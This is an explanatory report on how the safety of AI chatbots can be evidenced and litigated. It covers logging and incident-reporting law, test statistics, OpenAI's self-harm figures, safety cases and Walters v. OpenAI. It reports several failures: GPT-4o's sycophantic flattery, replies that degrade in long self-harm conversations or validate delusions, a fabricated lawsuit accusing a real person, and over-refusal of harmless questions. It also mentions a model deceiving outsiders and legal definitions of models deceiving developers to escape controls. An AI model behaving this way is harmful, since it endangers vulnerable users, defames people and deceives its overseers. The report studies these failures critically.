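With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer has no log of the conversation. If the operator kept none either, nobody can reconstruct the event. But replays are easier because the weights stay available after the developer has moved to newer models, and an expert can use a hash to check whether the operator's copy matches the published one. A mismatch would suggest that somebody had modified the model, perhaps removing its refusals.

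When one company rents a model from another, each holds part of the record. The pharmacy chain has the system prompt and what appeared on the man's screen, while the developer has the exact model version and its own classifiers' scores. Unless both logged a shared request number, matching their records among millions of similar requests could be difficult. Some developers agree not to store their business customers' traffic, in which case the developer's records may never have existed.

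### A post-mortem worth copying

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, without advance notice. Users found that the new version flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About a week later, OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

According to OpenAI's account, the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A lawyer whose client used ChatGPT on Saturday 26 April could tell from these dates which version had replied.

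OpenAI also wrote in the post-mortem that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

The part of OpenAI's account most worth copying is its description of the safeguards, which covers the checks that existed, what each one found, and whose doubts the company overruled. The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the users' reaction, and it now accepts that this was a mistake.

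The post-mortem doesn't include the test scores, the number of people affected or any finding on whether anyone was harmed, and outsiders can't compare it with the original records. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of opacity makes safety claims hard to verify and liability hard to establish. They compare this with aviation, where software standards require developers to keep documents that let an auditor trace the work throughout the software's life.

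### What the law requires companies to keep and report

OpenAI published its account voluntarily. Several laws now require companies to keep logs or report failures, but few of them would apply to the methotrexate conversation:

| Rule | Main duty | Start date | Would it cover the man's conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk |
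| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | 2 August 2026 on paper | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Track, document and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Possibly, if it runs on one of the largest models |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | 1 January 2026 | No |
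| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster reports | 1 January 2027 | No |

Kierans and colleagues explain that the AI Act mostly defines high-risk systems by their use, in areas such as biometric identification, education, employment and law enforcement. Answering a pharmacy's customers isn't one of the listed uses. The chatbot might still count as high-risk if the chain intended it to guide treatment, because EU law could then class it as a medical device. The chain would probably be the "provider", which has most of the duties under the Act, because that term covers whoever puts a system into service under its own name.

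The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging requirements from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. High-risk systems already on the market by the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

A log could comply with the EU AI Act and still be a poor record of one conversation. The Act's *Article 12* requires systems to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring operation, but it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so a company might leave out its thresholds. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep only the logs under their control, for at least six months. That is short compared with the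 three years an injured person generally has to sue under EU product liability law.

The incident rule, *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This directly protects evidence, because a company's natural reaction to the man's injury would be to rewrite the system prompt and lower the threshold that same day. The rule takes effect in August 2026, but the 2026 regulation also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty probably has nothing to apply to until December 2027. If the chatbot were a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the reporting rules for devices would cover injuries.

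Article 55 is more promising for the man. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident, whatever the product. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that sign the EU's code of practice must report the timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

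But the developer has to hear about the injury first. To help with this, the code requires signatories to watch the news and give deployers and users a way to report incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission's template for these reports contains a warning that companies can easily lose or overwrite evidence. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

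Another EU power applies even to chatbots that aren't high-risk. When one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the 2026 regulation generally lets the EU's AI Office order that company to keep any data needed to check its compliance with the Act. The pharmacy chain rents its model, so this power wouldn't cover its chatbot. The power also wouldn't help claimants much, because the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

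### Why the American laws miss most injuries

SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

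The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, limits critical safety incidents to four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

A wrong dose is none of these. On the published facts, the Mythos 5 incident is probably not one either, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived outsiders, not its developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a much broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm. Under that definition, a pharmacist who corrected the chatbot before the man took a second tablet could have reported the error.

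The New York law still creates some records that might help in an ordinary case. A developer must publish the release date of each new or substantially modified model, which makes unannounced updates harder. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. But the frameworks cover catastrophic risks, so they are unlikely to include a rule about dose filters. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is closer to everyday use. It requires operators to publish their protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it exempts bots used only for customer service.

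Even when an incident must be reported, the injured person may never see the report. CalMatters (2025) found that the public can't obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests, and that the copies sent to lawmakers may have trade secrets removed. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and New York will publish anonymised totals from 2028. The RAISE Act lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. It gives injured people no right to sue under it. Someone like the man would have to get the records through his own lawsuit.

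### The case for deleting

Keeping every conversation for years would help people like him, but it would also create an archive of what other users told chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and crimes. Hackers could steal the archive, and police or a hostile spouse's lawyer could demand parts of it. Some people would stop asking for help if they knew the conversation would be kept. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and that law overrides Article 19's six-month minimum where the two conflict.

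A company can partly solve this by keeping different records for different lengths of time. Model versions, system prompts, thresholds and old protocols rarely contain anything about users, so it could keep them for ten years with little risk to anyone's privacy. That would preserve the record of the threshold change of 2 June, but not the score of 0.72, because that score is tied to the man's own message.

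A company could delete most conversations quickly and keep those that triggered a safeguard or led to a complaint. But the worst failures may not trigger any safeguard. On 9 June no alert went out, and if the man complained only after a long stay in hospital, a company with a 30-day deletion rule would already have erased the chat.

Alternatively, the user could keep the conversation and the company could keep only its hash. The chatbot would offer the man a file containing the exchange, the model version and the classifier's score. The company would add a random string to the file before hashing it, so that nobody could work out a short message by hashing likely guesses. If he sued two years later, the hash would show that he hadn't changed the file, and the company would have been unable to read the conversation in the meantime. This only works for people who save the file, and few patients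 would think to do that after asking how often to take a tablet.

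## How can a developer show that its safeguards worked?

Suppose the pharmacy chain has kept every record, and its lawyer tells the court that a dose filter protected its customers. The lawyer could mean that the chain had such a filter, that the filter was running when the man asked his question, or that it stops most wrong doses. These are different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still have gone wrong |
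|---|---|---|
| The safeguard existed | Design documents, code, a dated safety protocol | Nobody had switched it on for this product |
| It was operating | Log entries showing that it checked this reply, with its version and threshold | It checked the reply and let it through |
| It was effective | Tests of how often harmful replies get through with and without it, plus monitoring in use | The tests didn't resemble the real conversation |

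A chain that buys a filter and writes it into its protocol proves only that the filter existed. A log of 40 blocked replies in June proves that the filter was running, but doesn't show how many wrong doses it missed.

Effectiveness is also awkward to argue in a lawsuit, because the man did receive a wrong dose. The chain can't say that its safeguards worked for him, so it can only try to show that their overall failure rate is low and his case was a rare exception.

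### What a clean test proves

Suppose the chain puts 3,000 dosing questions to its chatbot and gets no wrong doses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

By the statistical rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is about 3/n. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrong doses in a million similar conversations. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000. To lower the bound to one in a million, the chain would need about three million clean results.

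The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. If an engineer wrote the 3,000 questions by making 30 versions of each of 100 questions, each about a different drug, the filter may pass or fail all 30 versions of a question together. In the worst case, the tests provide only 100 independent results, and the bound rises to about 3%. A court should ask how many distinct situations a test covered as well as how many prompts it used.

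It also matters whether the rate of harmful replies is measured per reply or per person. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months may receive 1,000 replies. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, that person has about a 63% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions about its own alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

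### Why test conversations differ from real ones

Even a very large test can bound the failure rate only for conversations like those in the test. OpenAI, for example, builds its main published safety tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and runs them on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in ChatGPT. The error rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary use, and a good score is no evidence that the classifiers work.

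Other tests are too easy. Developers increasingly use one model to play the user and another to grade the replies. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users disclose more about themselves than real people do, give more positive feedback and are easier to satisfy. A simulated patient might volunteer that he takes methotrexate for arthritis, while a real one might type "how often do i take these". In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians reviewed the simulated users in an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, and their median rating for how realistically the users communicated was 3 out of 5.

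Real transcripts solve that problem but bring others. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and had current models write the next reply. Most of the original conversations had been with GPT-4o. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, it behaved much better than it had originally. They had expected some improvement, because they had picked conversations that went badly, and new runs would tend to go better by chance alone. But the replays also lacked the system prompts, memory and perhaps the exact model version of the original chats. The researchers conclude that their test may underestimate how badly models behave in some real settings. An expert who replays the man's conversation without those records would face the same difficulty.

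OpenAI has conceded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use. It had given some staff a model built to work alone for long periods, and they saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour and strengthened the safeguards before restoring it.

### OpenAI's figures on self-harm

The most detailed public evidence about a consumer safeguard concerns people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week. It also reported how an update to GPT-5 had changed the replies:

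| What OpenAI measured | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations | 91% compliant, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 | Automated graders |
| A sample of 630 from difficult self-harm conversations | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Clinicians |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 65% fewer non-compliant replies about self-harm | OpenAI's own estimate |

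"Compliant" means a reply fits OpenAI's own description of good behaviour. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies across the mental health topics, so experts would dispute many of the grades. The clinicians' results also do not confirm the automated ones, because each row compares the new model with a different predecessor.

Repeating a measurement can also change the result. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published with the October figures, gave the August version 0.874 and the October version 0.933 on messages expressing an intent to self-harm. A month later, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 gave both versions 0.893, so that test no longer showed an improvement. On requests for self-harm instructions, the October version still scored well above the August one, at 0.943 against 0.858. OpenAI has since warned that its graders and test data change over time.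 A company that wants to rely on a before-and-after comparison in court should keep the exact prompts and grader so that the other side's expert can repeat the test.

Later models haven't improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the self-harm score fell from 0.923 to 0.895, and from 0.920 to 0.911 in simulated conversations where the user reacts to the model. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm replies during live testing, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The live result may be accurate, or the test may have included too few people in crisis to reveal a small change.

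The 0.911 is also a share of messages. If failures were independent, a ten-reply conversation would have a 39% chance of containing no violation. Failures probably cluster in the worst conversations, so the real figure would be higher, but OpenAI doesn't report it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that is closer to real use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and graded the results automatically. It forecast that the share of replies breaking its mental health policy would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating an older model whose real rates it knew, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

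A claimant's lawyer should always ask which messages such a tiny percentage covers, because most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with mental health. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the model mishandled one in ten of those, the failure rate over all messages would be only 0.005%.

### Long conversations

Two months before the October figures, OpenAI had described a weakness in its safeguards that short tests would miss. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in the month when the parents of the teenager Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide, it wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards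 should have prevented. OpenAI also wrote that some content had escaped blocking because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

In October, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it announced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses had improved by 50% in long self-harm conversations, and by 39% where the signs were spread over several chats. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how often the model now responds safely. A 50% improvement could take a model from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

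Outside researchers have found the same weakness. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. One of its lead authors also works at Microsoft AI, which had no model in the test. The researchers created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. Each user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each chatbot, 810 in total. The simulated users tried to provoke failures, and another model scored every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

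Scores got worse as conversations went on, most steeply with users showing signs of mania or psychosis. The chatbot often did harm through behaviour that would normally be kind, such as validating a belief. To check the automated grader, the researchers had 27 clinicians rate a sample of replies. The grader's scores correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation between two clinicians' scores (0.41). That supports the use of automated grading, but clinicians who agree so little with each other are a weak standard to check it against.

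Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, at 1.02 (lower is better), in tests where a second copy of the tested model played the user and Claude models were the judges. GPT-5 came second with 3.02. When an OpenAI model played the user and judged instead, Claude's score rose to 1.9. The researchers conclude that Claude's lead wasn't due to favouritism, but the 1.9 and the 3.02 come from different judges, so comparing them supports that conclusion less than it seems to.

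Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran the largest test of 2026. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to help make the simulated users realistic. The leading models were far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide outright. Most were still too willing to help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent, and they increasingly gave support and harmful material in the same reply. Such a reply would pass a test that only checks for a crisis hotline number.

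Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar pattern. The company Mpathic tested six models in 300 role plays that 50 clinicians designed, and the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous signs. A model that handles one danger well also may not handle another well. Northeastern University researchers found that eight popular chatbots lacked comparable protections for most other mental health conditions, including eating disorders and substance use.

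### Missed harms and false alarms

A chatbot could prevent every harmful reply by refusing to answer anything. So evidence that a safeguard catches dangerous conversations means little without evidence of how often it interferes with harmless ones.

Suppose a classifier checks a million users a week, of whom 1,500 are in danger, the same 0.15% that OpenAI estimated. The other numbers are invented:

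| Threshold | People in danger it catches | People in danger it misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,425 | 75 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Medium | 1,200 | 300 | 9,985 | 11% |
| High | 900 | 600 | 999 | 47% |

At the medium threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of the people who are fine, yet nine out of ten alerts are false because far more people are fine than in danger. OpenAI compares this to screening for rare diseases. Changing the threshold to reduce false alerts means missing more people in danger, and vice versa, so only a better classifier can reduce both errors.

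The right threshold for an alert depends on what the alert does. A message with a hotline number would only briefly annoy a healthy user, so the company could set a low threshold for it. A call to the police is a serious intrusion, and in August 2025 OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Refusals can also keep useful answers from people who might need them, such as a student or a worried parent. In a study described in PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered the most dangerous questions. But Gemini also directly answered only 25% of the least dangerous ones, such as requests for suicide statistics, while the other two answered them all.

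Misses are harder to count than false alarms. Staff who review the alerts will soon learn how many are false, but the people the classifier missed are among the users it never flagged. At the medium threshold, there are 300 missed people among nearly 989,000 unflagged users, so a random sample of 3,000 unflagged users would contain about one. A company that reports how many people its classifier catches should therefore explain how it looked for those it missed.

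### The safety case

No single test answers all these questions. In other dangerous industries, companies put the answers together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The pharmacy chain's might look like this:

- **Claim:** at most one in 10,000 dosing questions gets a reply with a wrong dose.
- **Argument:** the system prompt keeps wrong doses down to 1% of replies, and the filter blocks 99% of those.
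- **Evidence:** test results for the prompt and the filter, logs showing that both are running, and a record of who can change them.

Setting out the reasoning makes it easier to challenge. The figure of one in 10,000 comes from multiplying the chatbot's 1% error rate by the filter's 1% miss rate, which is valid only if the filter catches this chatbot's mistakes as well as it caught the ones in its test. If the chain built the filter on the same model as the chatbot, both may make the same mistake, such as treating methotrexate as a daily drug. If the filter missed half of the chatbot's actual mistakes, the rate would be one in 200.

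Kierans and colleagues trace the method to nuclear energy and other safety-critical industries. Britain extended it to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to argue that its installation is safe, and the regulator decides whether to accept the argument. This suits AI because there is no agreed list of rules that would make a model safe.

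In 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four types: the model isn't capable of the harm, outside controls would stop the harm, the model can be trusted to behave well, or trustworthy AI advisers judge the model safe. Britain's AI institute helped write a template for an argument of the first type, about cyberattacks. Such arguments can quickly stop holding as models become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets and was below OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and OpenAI had to rely on controls and on the model's behaviour.

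The pharmacy chain could not have used the first type, since any chatbot can state a wrong dose. Its case has to rest on controls and on how the model behaves, so the chain again faces the difficulties of measuring rare failures.

### Audits and certificates

A safety case written by the company that profits from the product needs an outside check. An auditor examines the system and its records, while a certifier attests that they meet a published standard. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers, and under some proposals certified companies would receive legal protection.

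The value of a certificate depends on what the certifier examined. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate under it is evidence that the pharmacy chain has procedures for assessing and reducing risks, but it doesn't show how often the dose filter fails or whether the filter was on in June.

An auditor could pose as an ordinary user, send dosing questions to the live chatbot on random days, and compare the replies with the log. The auditor could also read a random sample of conversations that triggered no alert. Both checks require access that companies seldom give to outsiders.

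DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argue that independent researchers need such access all the time, because a company that reports on itself decides which harms are worth reporting, and outside benchmarks measure a system before anyone uses it. They describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could never retrieve the conversation. Unless somebody told OpenAI about him, its failure statistics wouldn't include his case. But a legal right of access may not be enough. The European Union already gives researchers one for the largest online platforms, and DeVerna and colleagues report that compliance has fallen well short.

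### When safety becomes paperwork

Critics of safety cases and audits say companies can produce both without making anything safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and a separate company had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that the adviser had not done its job properly. The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the document as a formality.

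Kierans and colleagues reply that companies should keep better documentation, recording the trade-offs they made and why, and showing that staff looked for problems. That is sensible, but a company can fake a record of its reasoning too. Requiring claims that an outsider could prove wrong gives stronger protection. An auditor can test the pharmacy chain's claim of one wrong dose in 10,000, but not a statement that it "takes dosing safety seriously". Supporting the numerical claim would take about 30,000 varied results with no wrong doses, but if the true rate were one in 200, there would be a 95% chance of at least one wrong dose in the first 600.

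## Can evidence of safeguards defeat a negligence claim?

Evidence of safeguards can defeat a negligence claim. If the pharmacy chain uses its tests, protocols and logs to persuade the court that it took reasonable care, the claim fails, even though its chatbot put a customer in hospital.

OpenAI won partly on evidence of this kind in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided on 19 May 2025.

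### The lawsuit that ChatGPT invented

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, used ChatGPT to summarise a new lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation on whose board he sat, had sued the attorney general of Washington state. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl had already seen a press release about the suit and had a copy of the complaint. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary.

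He then opened a new chat and entered only a link to the complaint. The version he was using couldn't open links, as its first reply stated. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT summarised an imaginary lawsuit about a treasurer who had embezzled money from the foundation. On his next attempt, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's. Walters had never been the treasurer, and the foundation had never sued him.

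Riehl searched for news of the accusation and found none. The case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. He then called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. He established this in about an hour and a half, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, and never published the claim.

The two sides disagreed about what Riehl believed in the meantime. OpenAI stressed that he knew at once that the summary was wrong and that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quoted other parts of the same testimony, including "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point".

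### Why OpenAI won

Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

One ground for the ruling was that the output had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts. Riehl had used ChatGPT for months, and it displayed a warning below the text box that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The judge held that a reasonable user in his position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it.

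Another reason was that Walters suffered no damage. He admitted this under oath, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages.

The remaining reason was that Walters hadn't proved fault. A private person suing for defamation in Georgia must show at least negligence. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or probably false. The judge found that Walters was a public figure on gun rights and had shown neither negligence nor actual malice.

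OpenAI's evidence of care came mainly from an expert, Christopher Jules White. He described how the company trained its models on enormous amounts of data and then refined them with human feedback. He added that every major model sometimes invents things, and that no developer could feasibly check every answer for accuracy as the model produced it. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) quotes the order, in which the judge concluded that "OpenAI exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT". She relied on the company's "industry-leading efforts" to reduce invented answers and its "robust and recurrent warnings".

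Walters cited no expert of his own. He asserted in his brief that OpenAI hadn't denied being negligent, although OpenAI had devoted a section to the point. He added that negligence is normally a question for the jury. His main argument was that OpenAI had released ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the judge's answer in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. She wrote that Walters's rule would make a developer liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", and that this would be strict liability.

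OpenAI's evidence showed that its safeguards existed and that its warnings were on Riehl's screen, but it showed much less about how well they worked. Neither side said in its brief how often ChatGPT made false accusations against real people. In the closest thing to a test, Riehl and Walters each entered Riehl's messages again the next day and failed to reproduce the error. OpenAI cited this in its favour, but if the error occurred one time in ten, two attempts would both miss it 81% of the time.

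An opposing expert could also have proposed a safeguard narrower than checking every fact in every answer, which may be impossible. Ordinary software can detect when a user sends a link to a model that can't open links, and it could have repeated the model's correct first reply each time Riehl tried again. The judge would then have had to weigh OpenAI's general efforts against its failure to take one inexpensive precaution.

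### How far the ruling reaches

*Walters* is the decision of one trial judge, so no other court has to follow it. Each of the judge's three reasons was enough to decide the case, so OpenAI would have won even if the judge had thought it careless. Goldman thinks the ruling offers only limited guidance on when developers are liable for invented answers, because the claim was so weak.

Few injury claims would share its weaknesses. The methotrexate patient believed the reply, acted on it and has hospital bills to prove the damage. Because he is suing over an injury, he doesn't need to show defamation or malice. Of the three reasons, only the finding on negligence could help the pharmacy chain, but the patient's lawyer would surely hire an expert.

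OpenAI also faced a long lawsuit despite its safeguards. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the court had earlier refused, without explanation, to dismiss the claim. OpenAI won only after discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Goldman counted at least six defence lawyers from three firms.

AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the ruling encourages developers to warn users and invest in reducing errors, and journalists to check chatbot output. That is plausible, although a ruling that credits effort without requiring an error rate gives developers little reason to measure one.

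### What reasonable care costs

Courts judge care by what a company knew, or should have known, when it acted, so an injury alone doesn't prove carelessness. For example, the pharmacy chain's higher alert threshold left the man's message unread, but a court might well find the threshold reasonable because it got help to more patients in danger.

The best-known way to make this judgment precise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

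B < P × L

When a precaution would prevent only some of the accidents, the right-hand side should include only the losses it would prevent. Suppose a company's chatbot causes three serious incidents a year at $5 million each, and a filter that costs $2 million a year would prevent 40% of them:

3 × $5 million × 40% = $6 million

The filter prevents $6 million of harm for $2 million, so a company that left it out was negligent.

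The company's expert would dispute the 40% figure. The filter is worth its cost only if it prevents more than about 13% of incidents ($2 million out of $15 million), and a filter that does well in tests may do much worse in real conversations. A company that never tested the filter would have little basis for this argument.

The calculation also leaves out the harmless answers that the filter blocks. Suppose it wrongly refuses a million questions a year, and each refusal costs the user $3 in time, such as a wait on the phone to a pharmacist. That adds $3 million to the burden, bringing it to $5 million, and the filter is still worth having. At $5 per refusal, the burden is $7 million, and a reasonable company could leave the filter out. The result depends on the cost per refusal, which hardly anyone measures. Some refusals also do far more harm than wasting time, such as when a patient who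 can't get an answer about a missed dose stops taking the drug.

Leaving refusals aside, the formula also shows when a company can stop adding safeguards. Suppose each new one costs $2 million a year and prevents 40% of the incidents that remain:

| Safeguard | Yearly harm before adding it | Harm it prevents | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $15 million | $6 million | Yes |
| Second | $9 million | $3.6 million | Yes |
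| Third | $5.4 million | $2.2 million | Barely |
| Fourth | $3.2 million | $1.3 million | No |

A company with the first three safeguards has taken reasonable care, but its chatbot still causes about two serious incidents every three years. The victims would lose a negligence claim, so their lawyers would have to argue instead that the product was defective.

Judges rarely give juries the formula. Under California's standard instruction for negligence claims about products, jurors are told to weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. Jurors may also object to a company that put a price on its customers' injuries and decided that preventing them cost too much. But the arithmetic is useful to both sides because they have to name a particular safeguard and say what it would have achieved, which nobody did in *Walters*.

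### When the whole industry does the same

Companies often defend themselves by showing that they did what their competitors do. This is good evidence of reasonable care because it suggests that their precautions were practical and that others saw no need for more. But it isn't proof, because a whole industry can be careless.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast sailed into a gale, and two of the barges sank. A radio receiver would have picked up the storm warnings, but most tug owners didn't supply one. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

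White's evidence that every major model generates false information is an argument from custom. It shows that OpenAI was no worse than its rivals, but a claimant relying on *The T.J. Hooper* would ask whether they had all omitted an inexpensive precaution. Custom carried more weight than usual in *Walters*. OpenAI cited Georgia authority that the standard of care for publishers is "to a substantial degree, set by the profession itself", and that a claimant normally needs an expert to prove it. Medical negligence law has traditionally deferred to professional practice in a similar way, but courts follow *The T.J. Hooper* for most other injuries.

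Goldman also warns that OpenAI, as the biggest company in its market, "essentially sets its own industry standard" and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies without its resources may not. He expects expensive arguments about what the industry is, what its standards are, and whether a defendant should have adopted something better.

The Hand formula partly addresses both worries. It compares what a company did with the precautions it could have taken, so a market leader can fall short of reasonable care even when nobody does better. It also requires less of a small company. One with a hundredth of the traffic would prevent only $60,000 of harm a year with the same filter, so it wouldn't have to spend $2 million building one, though it might have to rent one.

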